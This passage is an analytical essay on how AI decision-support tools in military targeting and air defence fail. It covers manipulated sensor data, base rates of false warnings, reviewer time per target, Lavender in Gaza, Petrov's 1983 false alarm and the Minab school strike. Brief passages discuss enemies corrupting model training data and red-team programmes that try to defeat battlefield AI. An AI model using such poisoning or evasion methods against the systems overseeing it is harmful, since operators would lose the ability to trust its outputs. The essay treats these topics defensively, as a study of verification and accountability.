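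In Autrey's experiment, by contrast, people could have found the alterations. Thirty-two participants, mostly students at the institute, compared radar reports with network reports and pressed a button when the two did not match. About half the tracks had a discrepancy, probably far more than a real enemy would risk. Participants reported 16% of the discrepancies in one 20-minute session and 19% in the next.

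A short lesson between the sessions did not help. Participants who learned to compare the content of reports caught only 8% both before and after the lesson, while those who had no lesson caught 23% in the later session. These low rates somewhat understate people's ability to detect manipulation, because participants were overloaded and some stopped using the button when it gave no response. Participants answered only about half of the questions about the lesson correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a longer course could do.

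Attention also fades during a watch. Langhals (2001), in *The Affect of Varying Arousal Methods upon Vigilance and Error Detection*, falsified 10 of 55 tracks on a display and gave Air Force officers a secure set of radar messages to check the display against. Some officers received repeated reminders that an attack was possible. Reminders that combined a pop-up message with a tone slowed the decline in detection over 20 minutes, but a tone alone did not. The design called for 48 officers in eight groups, or about six per group, which is too few to justify more than trying such reminders in an exercise.

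### When suspicion discards good advice

Warning people about deception has had mixed results. Rockwell, in *Deception Detection*, found that warning people about forged email made them neither more aware of it nor better at spotting it. Biros, George and Zmud (2005), in *Inside the Fence*, ran a field experiment with people who used data to make decisions. Classroom training had no effect, but warnings about poor data raised detection. Adding training just before the task raised detection further but also led to more false alarms. Even the people who did best found only 25% of the manipulated data.

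False alarms lead to a serious objection to all this vigilance, which is that people who constantly expect deception will throw away good predictions. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, provides the clearest evidence for it. Forty graduate students and officer cadets directed simulated aircraft and could accept the software's recommendations or give the orders by hand. Half of them read that an attack had made the recommendations about 15% less effective and reliable. Half had a light workload and half had about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with. The table gives the share of recommendations that they accepted:

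| | No warning | Warned of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Light workload | 82% | 42% |
| Heavy workload | 84% | 62% |

No attack had taken place, and all four groups used the same software. The warned participants therefore rejected many recommendations that were as good as those the others accepted. Even if the warning had been true, this reaction would have meant losing many good recommendations. Suppose 85 of 100 recommendations are good, and officers with a light workload accept 42 of the 100 without being able to tell good from bad. They reject about nine bad recommendations and about 49 good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which may be true of missile launches but is unlikely for supply routes.

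The participants with a heavy workload reported in questionnaires that they distrusted the software just as much, but they used it more. An enemy who alters data during the busiest hour of a battle may therefore face the least checking. Daly also notes that making an opponent believe in an attack could slow the opponent's decisions. Even a rumour of an attack could help the enemy if it led staff to abandon a sound tool.

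In Langhals's experiment, the more vigilant officers aged 35 and over were less productive because they reported errors that did not exist or took too long over real ones, but the more vigilant younger officers were, if anything, more productive. The evidence supports warnings that are specific and temporary. A warning such as "Check aircraft identities from the northern radar by telephone until 14:00" gives an officer a specific check to make without casting doubt on unrelated predictions, such as convoy forecasts, as "the system may be compromised" would.

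These experiments are less independent than they look, because David Biros supervised the theses by Fields, Autrey, Langhals and Daly and co-wrote the paper on the field experiment, and three of the four theses used the same simulator. The thesis participants also used unfamiliar software for at most a couple of hours.

### Defences and what they cost

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The shootdowns of friendly aircraft illustrate the problem, since a person approved each shot based on a false label. An approver needs evidence that has not itself been manipulated.

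The most direct way to check whether a prediction has been manipulated is to use an independent source. For the fuel column, this might be a scout close enough to see soldiers as well as vehicles, or a check on whether the village still produces its usual radio traffic. The scout may be at risk and may need an hour to get into position. An officer with 80 seconds before a missile arrives cannot wait that long, so the staff has to arrange independent sources in advance for decisions that must be made quickly. It also has to avoid penalising officers for the delay when they ask for a check.

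Records of where data came from would have shown that the three reports were really one. Each item on the map needs a record of its original sensor, the time of observation, and the people and programs that changed it. If a sensor later proves compromised, the staff can remove everything derived from it and keep the rest. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered an image since the camera recorded it, but not whether the launcher in the image is real or a wooden decoy. The records take effort to maintain, and allies' older equipment may not supply them. Officers may also start to ignore true reports because they lack a signature.

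Random manual checks are good at finding widespread alteration. If an intruder has changed 5% of 400 map entries, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes each, those checks take ten hours. If the intruder changed only the one entry that matters, the same 60 checks have a 15% chance of finding it. It therefore makes sense to check every entry that a strike depends on and use random checks for the rest. As with the bridge's load limit, the checker has to compare each entry with a source outside the tool.

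Checking predictions against a second model takes less labour per item but produces many disagreements. Suppose two models each label 90% of 400 vehicles correctly as military or civilian, and their mistakes are unrelated. Even without enemy interference, they will disagree on about 72 vehicles, and someone has to resolve each case. They will also agree on the wrong label for about four. If both models learned from the same corrupted data, they will disagree less often because they share more errors, and the comparison will miss those errors. A model from a different supplier, trained on different data, provides a better check but may still mislabel the same decoy.

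Software can also help staff question their reasoning. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a US intelligence research programme intended to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. Such software could help staff notice that all their evidence that a village is quiet comes from one flight.

People must decide how to respond when software flags possible manipulation, and their intuition may be no more accurate than the software. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, an automated system identified true and false statements about people's plans with 69% accuracy. When human judges could overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. Statements about personal plans are very different from radar tracks, but the result is a reason to require officers to cite evidence when they dismiss a manipulation warning.

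Testers can also attack a tool before the enemy does. DARPA's GARD programme developed ways to defend models against deception and to test them. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER, which is to build a team that will assess AI-enabled battlefield systems by trying to defeat them. Such tests cover only the attacks that the team tries.

When these checks fail or there is no time for them, a fallback procedure that uses neither the tool nor its data limits the damage. If officers at the coastal air base switch off the attack forecast but look up flight plans in the same altered database, they will still reach the same wrong answer. They need a telephone line to the civil air-traffic centre and a radar picture that does not pass through the suspect network. The base will handle fewer tracks while they practise with only these sources, and its commander has to accept that in peacetime.

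## Deciding whether to act on a prediction

Even after a staff has tested a tool, trained with it and checked its data for tampering, an officer still has to decide what to do about each prediction. When a tool is used to detect something rare, most of its warnings can be wrong even if the tool is accurate.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 tracks appear in an air-defence region in a month, of which 100 are hostile. The tool flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the others.

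| | Hostile | Not hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Flagged by the tool | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Also flagged by a second, independent source | 90 | 25 | 78% |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right. An officer who has heard that the tool is "95% accurate" could easily take a flag to mean a 95% chance that the aircraft is hostile. But the 95% is the share of hostile tracks that the tool flags. The officer needs to know how many of the flagged tracks are hostile, which depends on the base rate. During a raid in which half of the tracks are hostile, a flag is right 95% of the time. In a quiet month with ten hostile tracks, it is right less than 2% of the time.

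If a second source of equal quality must also flag a track, the share of flagged tracks that are hostile rises from 16% to about 78%. The second source also misses some, so an officer who waits for both flags misses about ten of the 100 hostile tracks instead of five. If both sources make the same errors, for example because they use the same outdated flight plans, the share stays near 16%.

The base rate of real attacks is even lower in missile warning. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig reports that US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls about possible missile launches a year in 1979 and 1980. They judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening, and none was an attack.

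### What to ask before acting

At the coastal air base, the tool flags an aircraft that is 120 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres per second. The officer should ask how likely the aircraft is to be hostile, whether the proposed action can be undone, what would be lost by waiting, and what can still be checked in the time left.

The figures above give an answer of 16% to the first question. That is enough to justify steps the base can reverse, such as sending up a fighter or moving people into shelters, but not shooting down a possible airliner, which nobody can undo. It makes sense to ask early whether a step is reversible, because a reversible step can go ahead while the checks continue.

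The risk of waiting depends on how late the officer can still act. If the battery has to fire before the aircraft comes within 30 kilometres, the officer has six minutes, which is enough for both a radio call and a telephone call to the civil air-traffic centre. Waiting adds little risk until that time is nearly over. Each answer changes the probability that the officer started with, but a check is worth making only if some possible answer would change the decision.

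For a missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second, the same calculation gives one minute. However, no airliner flies that fast, so the main innocent explanation is a radar error. It is therefore useful to check whether a second radar also detects the object, which software can do in seconds.

On 3 June 1980, the US Strategic Air Command responded to a false missile warning with a step it could reverse. Its display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. A faulty computer chip had been inserting the number 2 into messages that should have reported no missiles.

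Starting the engines was defensible the first time, but the command did it again when the fault returned on 6 June. By then, Podvig notes, everyone knew that the system was producing false messages. People can take a reversible step out of habit because it seems harmless, but it can alarm an opponent who sees bombers preparing to take off and does not know why.

### Why the duty to verify is not a trade of costs

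The rule for alerts, which weighs the harm of a missed attack against the harm of a false alarm, would be dangerous if a commander used it to decide when to fire. If missing an attack were 19 times as harmful as shooting down an innocent aircraft, a commander following the rule would fire whenever the chance of hostility exceeded 5%. The base would then fire at all 590 flagged tracks, 495 of which would not be hostile.

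The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective. An airliner does not become one just because a missed attack would do great harm to the base. Once a target is verified, the commander compares the expected civilian harm from striking it with the expected military advantage.

The Israeli military likewise says that its officers must assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each strike, "and not categorically" (IDF, 2024). A standing order to strike everyone whom a tool scores above 80% would violate this requirement. Officers would also be relying on the tool's average error rate instead of verifying each person.

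The likelihood and consequences of each outcome still matter to verification. The law does not require certainty, and what is feasible depends on time and danger, so an officer with one minute does not have to make a ten-minute check. An enemy missile may impose that time limit, but a headquarters can also create it by generating more targets than its staff can review. In the second case, the headquarters could make more checking feasible by slowing down.

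### How many minutes each target gets

If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift, they have 14,400 minutes in total, or about 14 minutes per target, assuming no breaks and a steady flow of nominations. If two people have to review each target separately, the time falls to about seven minutes. If ten reviewers are on duty when 300 nominations arrive within two hours, they have four minutes for each.

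In 14 minutes, a reviewer can check the date of an image and look for the building on a list of protected sites. The reviewer probably doesn't have time to wait for another drone pass, which may be the only way to learn whether people have moved in since the image was taken.

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system in which the software's rate of output, not the number of staff, determines how much each officer has to monitor. Officers then have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. A commander can prevent this by setting a minimum review time and limiting target nominations to the number that staff can review. If each target took 30 minutes, the system's 20 reviewers could handle 480 a day, and the rest would have to wait.

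The 1,000 or more strikes on the first day of the war with Iran match the example. Over 38 days, the 13,000 strikes averaged about 340 a day, which would give 20 reviewers 42 minutes for each. The actual times could be shorter, because reviewers also have to examine the nominations they reject, or longer, because staffs had presumably studied many of the targets before the war. The number of reviewers and the time they spent do not appear to be public.

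### What speed gains and what it can hide

Acting quickly on a prediction may save lives, because a destroyed radar cannot guide missiles at aircrews and a mobile launcher found ten minutes too late may already have fired. Klare reports that US officials credit Maven with helping to disable Iranian forces quickly and keep them from recovering. The 13,000 targets included 1,500 air-defence targets and more than 2,000 command-and-control targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said the tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". This speed plausibly saved lives, but the officials did not estimate how many.

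Faster analysis can also leave more time for checking. The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports a former Israeli military leader's claim that software cut a week's work to 30 minutes by searching years of satellite images for small changes that might reveal a buried rocket launcher or a tunnel. A headquarters could use the time saved to verify what the software found or to look for more targets. The investigation, reprinted in NZ Herald, reports that the Israeli military used a tool called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to add hundreds of targets quickly when it needed more to keep up the pace of its campaign in Gaza.

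Critics of this pace worry that approval will become "a mere formality", as Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, put it. A high approval rate does not show whether this has happened because, as Richard and colleagues point out, approvals rise both when a system improves and when people stop checking it. They recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons. If tests suggest that 90% of a tool's nominations are right, careful reviewers should reject about 100 of every 1,000. If they reject only five, either they are missing most of the errors or the tool is much more accurate than the tests suggested. A second team could find out which by re-examining a random sample of the approvals with no time limit.

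### Disputed review times in Gaza

The best-known report of very short reviews was published in April 2024 by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one unnamed source says that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, officers did this knowing that the system was right about 90% of the time.

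Later articles repeat the figure in different forms. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes a 20-second review as a procedure for urgent targets and says the army routinely ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80%. The National may have used separate sources, but repeating the first account adds no evidence.

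The Israeli military denies that Lavender selects targets. The IDF told the Guardian that it is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer public account, updated in October 2026, the IDF says that an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think the reports that decisions were made within seconds are probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

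The military describes its rules, while the unnamed officers describe what people did, so the two accounts are partly about different things. A procedure can require an independent examination without specifying how long it should take, and the military's account gives no review times. On this evidence, officers plausibly approved some targets within seconds, but nobody has shown that this was the norm. Time-stamped approval records would settle the question.

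The reported 90% is also ambiguous. If it is the share of marked people who were militants, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants, and checking that a target is male would catch none of the wrongly marked men. It could instead mean that the system correctly classified 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else. In a population of two million with 30,000 militants, it would then mark 27,000 militants and 197,000 other people, so 12% of the marks would be right. The report of "tens of thousands" of marked people fits the first meaning better.

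### RYaN and the forecast of a first strike

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union ran a programme to predict a Western nuclear attack. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers to watch for Western preparations for a nuclear first strike. No strike came, and the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, notes that there was no evidence that NATO intended one.

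The KGB also had a computer model. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes it as a database of 40,000 weighted elements that compared Soviet power with American power. The model fixed American power at 100, and its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

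A score of 45 is an estimate of relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The KGB's analysts inferred the risk of an attack from the score by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model could not test that assumption, however many elements it contained. Its weights reportedly came from factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, which included no nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed country.

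Intelligence officers abroad also worked through a checklist. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses East German secret-police files that list 292 indicators, some as minor as activity in the White House parking lot. Even with no attack in preparation, about three indicators would look abnormal in an average week if each had a 1% chance of doing so. Nobody could measure how much more often they would look abnormal before a real attack, because there had never been one.

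The reporting rules made this worse. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and Moscow responded to alarming reports by asking for more. The number of reports therefore depended partly on how worried Moscow already was. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, was sceptical and wanted constant assessments of whether events amounted to a crisis. Fischer finds that the two services apparently never fully dealt with the risk of a false positive.

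Fischer also finds no sign that they ranked or weighted the indicators, and says that they apparently never solved their software problems. These findings are hard to reconcile with the American description of a working model with 40,000 weights. The two accounts may describe different parts of the effort, one comparing national strength and the other tracking signs of an attack. The American board relied on intelligence reports about the model, so its exact figures may not be reliable.

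It is also unclear how far the model influenced Soviet leaders. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that they had made contingency plans based on the model's results. In the month he launched RYaN, Andropov said privately that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, then added, "Maybe I am wrong."

During Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of unusual Soviet activity and did not respond. The board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had made it on instinct because nobody had told them what such signs might mean. It recommended giving each explanation two weights, one for its probability and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Even if the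 officers had thought there was only a 10% chance that Soviet fear was genuine, restraint would have made sense, because it had few drawbacks and they could still raise their own alert later.

### The false warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an early-warning centre near Moscow received a satellite alert of a missile launch from the United States. Alerts of four more launches followed within minutes. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) conclude in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds rather than light from missile engines.

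The display showed the warning's reliability as "highest". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalls that the signal had passed 28 or 29 checks, and that he doubted a real one could have passed them all so cleanly. All the checks used data from the same satellite system, so passing them was much weaker evidence than a report from a separate sensor would have been.

Petrov had also learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, so a warning of five missiles did not match what he expected. If he thought a real attack had a 5% chance of starting with so few missiles, and a false alarm had a 50% chance of showing so few, that fact alone would have lowered a 50% estimate of an attack to about 9%. He also knew the software. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time refining the system's algorithms, and the system had entered service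 the previous year, before it was fully ready.

Other operators told Petrov that they saw no missiles, but this may have been weaker evidence than it sounds. The BBC describes them as satellite radar operators, while Russia Matters refers to radars on the ground. Soviet ground radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack that would take roughly 30 minutes to arrive. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) cites an interview in which Petrov said he decided in under five minutes. Ground radars would have shown nothing that early, even if the missiles had been real.

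Petrov could act on his doubts because no rule limited how long he could think, and he could report a malfunction. The American operators in June 1980 had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they kept following their procedures. Podvig suggests that a checklist option to say they did not trust the display might have helped. Petrov also thought his civilian education mattered, because his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders.

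Stanislav Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no power to start one. Only a few political leaders could authorise a launch, the warning had apparently gone to the general staff automatically, and several levels of command stood between him and a decision. His report was also partly reversible, since ground radars could have contradicted it about ten minutes later, although by then the leadership would have lost much of its warning time.

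Petrov later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. His reasoning would have failed against a small surprise strike on the Soviet leadership, one of the attacks Moscow feared most. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once. This gave later duty officers a source of independent evidence, which Petrov had lacked.

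One success shows that a person can correctly disbelieve a confident warning, but not how often people would do so. That success could have happened even if officers in that position would make the right call only 5% of the time. The case is also famous because it went well. The crew of USS Vincennes likewise held to a belief that their system's data contradicted, but they were wrong.

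## Investigating failures after predictions were acted on

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, crew members sincerely but wrongly recalled that the plane had been descending. Investigators could show the mistake only because the ship's computers had recorded the plane's altitude. Investigating a decision-support system requires more records than these, because the fault may lie in the data, the tool, the person at the console or the organisation around them.

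### What to record

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and the date of the observation | Were the data wrong or out of date? |
| The versions of the software and model, their settings and any stored memory | Would the tool have made the mistake with good data? |
| The screen as each person saw it, including warnings and who dismissed them | What could that person have noticed? |
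| Each approval, with a name, a time and the items opened beforehand | Did anyone check, and how? |
| What other offices and databases held at the time | Could the organisation have known better? |

Suppose the coastal air base has shot down the airliner after relying on an outdated copy of the airliner's flight plan. With these records, an investigator can change one thing at a time. The investigator first puts the correct flight plan into the saved inputs and reruns the same version of the software. If the tool no longer forecasts an attack, the forecast depended on the outdated plan. If it still forecasts an attack, the tool itself has a fault, and the correct plan would not have saved the airliner. A language model's output may vary between runs, so the investigator needs the original output as well as many reruns.

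The investigator already knows that the aircraft was an airliner, which makes it harder to judge the officer fairly. To reduce this bias, the investigator can mix the recorded screens with those from 20 ordinary cases and show them all to officers from other bases, without telling them which case went wrong. If nine out of ten also accept the forecast in that case, replacing the officer won't help much, and the display, the training or the time limit is a more likely cause. If only one in ten accepts it, the investigator needs to find out why this officer did.

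Several faults may each have been necessary for the failure. If any one of a correct flight plan, a better forecast or a telephone call would have saved the airliner, dividing the blame into percentages makes no sense. The investigator can list all three faults and ask which would be easiest to prevent next time.

The last row of the table is the easiest to forget, because a tool cannot log information that never reached it. In the Minab case, one of the most important facts was stored in a different system, so even the records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require would not have included it.

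### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States has opened an investigation but has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and video.

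Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, gives more than 150, including 123 children. In March, Michigan Public (2026) published a figure of at least 165, and Iranian state media reported at least 175. By July, Iranian state media were reporting 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults.

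Even the time of the strike is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, cites the provincial governor, who put it at about 10:45. It also quotes a father who lost both his young sons, and who said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. US launch records could presumably settle the time, but they are not public.

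The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated the two since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The New York Times, in a report the Oman Observer carried as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), adds that the watchtowers had been removed, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. According to Just Security, the school also had a "years-long online presence".

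### A stale entry and a note that went nowhere

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US military's database of possible targets. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. An investigator would want to establish which office it was, since each could have assumed that the other was keeping the entry current.

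People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the Times that the DIA's entry labelled the school as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used that entry to create the strike coordinates. Accounts differ on what the officers thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the list described it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, reports that at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, using a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed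 out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the Pentagon's findings, reports that images from 2018 already showed the coloured walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, this evidence was visible in images as old as those the military used, but someone still had to look at them closely or compare them with older ones.

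### Warnings, checks and missing staff

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Three sources told CNN that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

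There were other chances to catch the mistake. US doctrine provides for target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, but the step is optional. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look over the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. A reviewer who saw only the old label and one picture would have had little reason to object.

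Understaffing may have weakened all these checks. One of the Post's sources thought that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command, and another said that planners had added hundreds of sites in the final weeks. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. The legal scholar Crootof criticized a more recent cut, which eliminated 166 civilian-harm positions. These accounts make understaffing a plausible cause, but no public evidence shows that additional staff would have reviewed this particular building.

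### What Maven did

The Post reports that the United States used the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets while planning the war, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. The Times reports that officers created the coordinates from DIA data. These accounts could both be true if Maven displayed or processed the same entry, but nobody has published the records that would show whether it did.

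In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who collect intelligence and study satellite photographs. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list before Maven existed, because the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades.

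According to news reports in September, the Pentagon's internal findings also listed over-reliance on AI as a cause. 凤凰网 reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

The earlier and later accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software had done it, they made the mistake, but their belief about the software helped cause it. This is a form of automation bias. The March accounts also came before investigators had finished interviewing the people involved.

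The reports are harder to reconcile on warnings. If alerts appeared and commanders overrode them, the software worked and the commanders made a bad decision. If staff waited for alerts that never came, someone had misunderstood what the software could do or had set it up badly. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes the second view, arguing that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so using old data was a configuration failure. Both could have happened, to different people or in different programs. Investigators could determine which account is right from a log of which alerts appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed them.

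### Whether a prediction failed

The stored label describing the building at Minab had been out of date for about a decade. Nothing published so far shows that a forecast failed there. If Maven ranked the site highly, it was ranking a mislabelled site. Albergotti's experts say that the military would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Correcting the label would therefore probably have prevented the strike without any change to the software.

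Using an old entry in a target list without checking it amounts to predicting that the place hasn't changed. If 1% of listed buildings change their use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years. The real rate is not public, but a headquarters could estimate it by rechecking a few hundred old entries at random. It could then display the result next to each target, for example "last checked 2016; about one entry in ten of this age is wrong".

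The same kind of error occurred without AI in 1999, when a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners wrongly assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

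### The unpublished investigation

Analysts normally review a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether it hit and damaged the intended target, and analysts completed both within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency, analysts study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen cites three sources who said that nobody had ordered the third stage and called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

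A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation announced in March was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run together. One of CNN's sources said they could have. The sources also suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the DIA's director had later lost his job.

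An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's report in April, according to members of Congress. The command then held on to the report, saying that the failures went back years and needed further study. CNN's sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, and that the people still planning strikes on Iran could not. Trump said that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report". The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, so its reported findings rest on the accounts of anonymous officials who cannot be questioned.

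The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. A criminal court would apply a higher standard and would also have to examine what particular people knew and intended. The central evidence of that would again be the record of warnings and approvals.

The state of the public evidence at each level, and the record that would improve it, is as follows:

| Level | Reported failure | Standing | Record that would help |
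|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The entry labelled a school as military | Supported by images and several reports | The entry's full edit history |
| Tool | Maven recommended the site | Reported, details unknown | Maven's saved output and its version |
| Operator | Staff expected Maven to find stale data | Reported by unnamed officials | What each reviewer opened, and for how long |
| Organisation | Commanders bypassed warnings, and a 2019 note never reached the database | Reported by unnamed sources | Override logs and requests for vetting |

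### Patriot in 2003

In the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the system detected real aircraft but put them in the wrong category. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *The Human Side of Automation*, attribute the system's attacks on friendly aircraft to "track misclassification problems".

A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, whose two crew members died. It found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's electronic identification was apparently not working, so it gave no reply that could have corrected the mistake. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry criticised the software's classification rules as too broad. It also found that the Patriot crew had trained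 on generic threats and had not learned to recognise false alarms, and that the battery lacked some of its communications equipment.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005, describing Patriot's operation as largely automatic and saying that crews had learned to trust the software. That trust had some basis for ballistic missiles, though aircraft belong to a different prediction region. Hawley and colleagues note that Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators only monitoring it.

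According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many more sorties than missiles, even a rare error could account for a substantial share of the missiles the software reported. If it had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones.

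Hawley and colleagues write that automation had moved Patriot operators from controlling each engagement to supervising a process, and that nobody understood this supervisory role well enough to say how to support it or train for it. Their report is a primer and does not measure how often crews accepted a wrong label.

### The Airwars study of Maven in Somalia

Investigating a single strike cannot show whether a tool makes such mistakes more common. In November 2026 Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, tried to answer that question for Somalia with *The Intercept*. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, takes the date of Maven's arrival, December 2017, from the journalist Katrina Manson's book and compares the two years before it with the two years after. The figures are in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third row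 of the table follows from the first two:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. Maven might have led to more strikes by finding more targets, or made each strike deadlier by finding the wrong ones.

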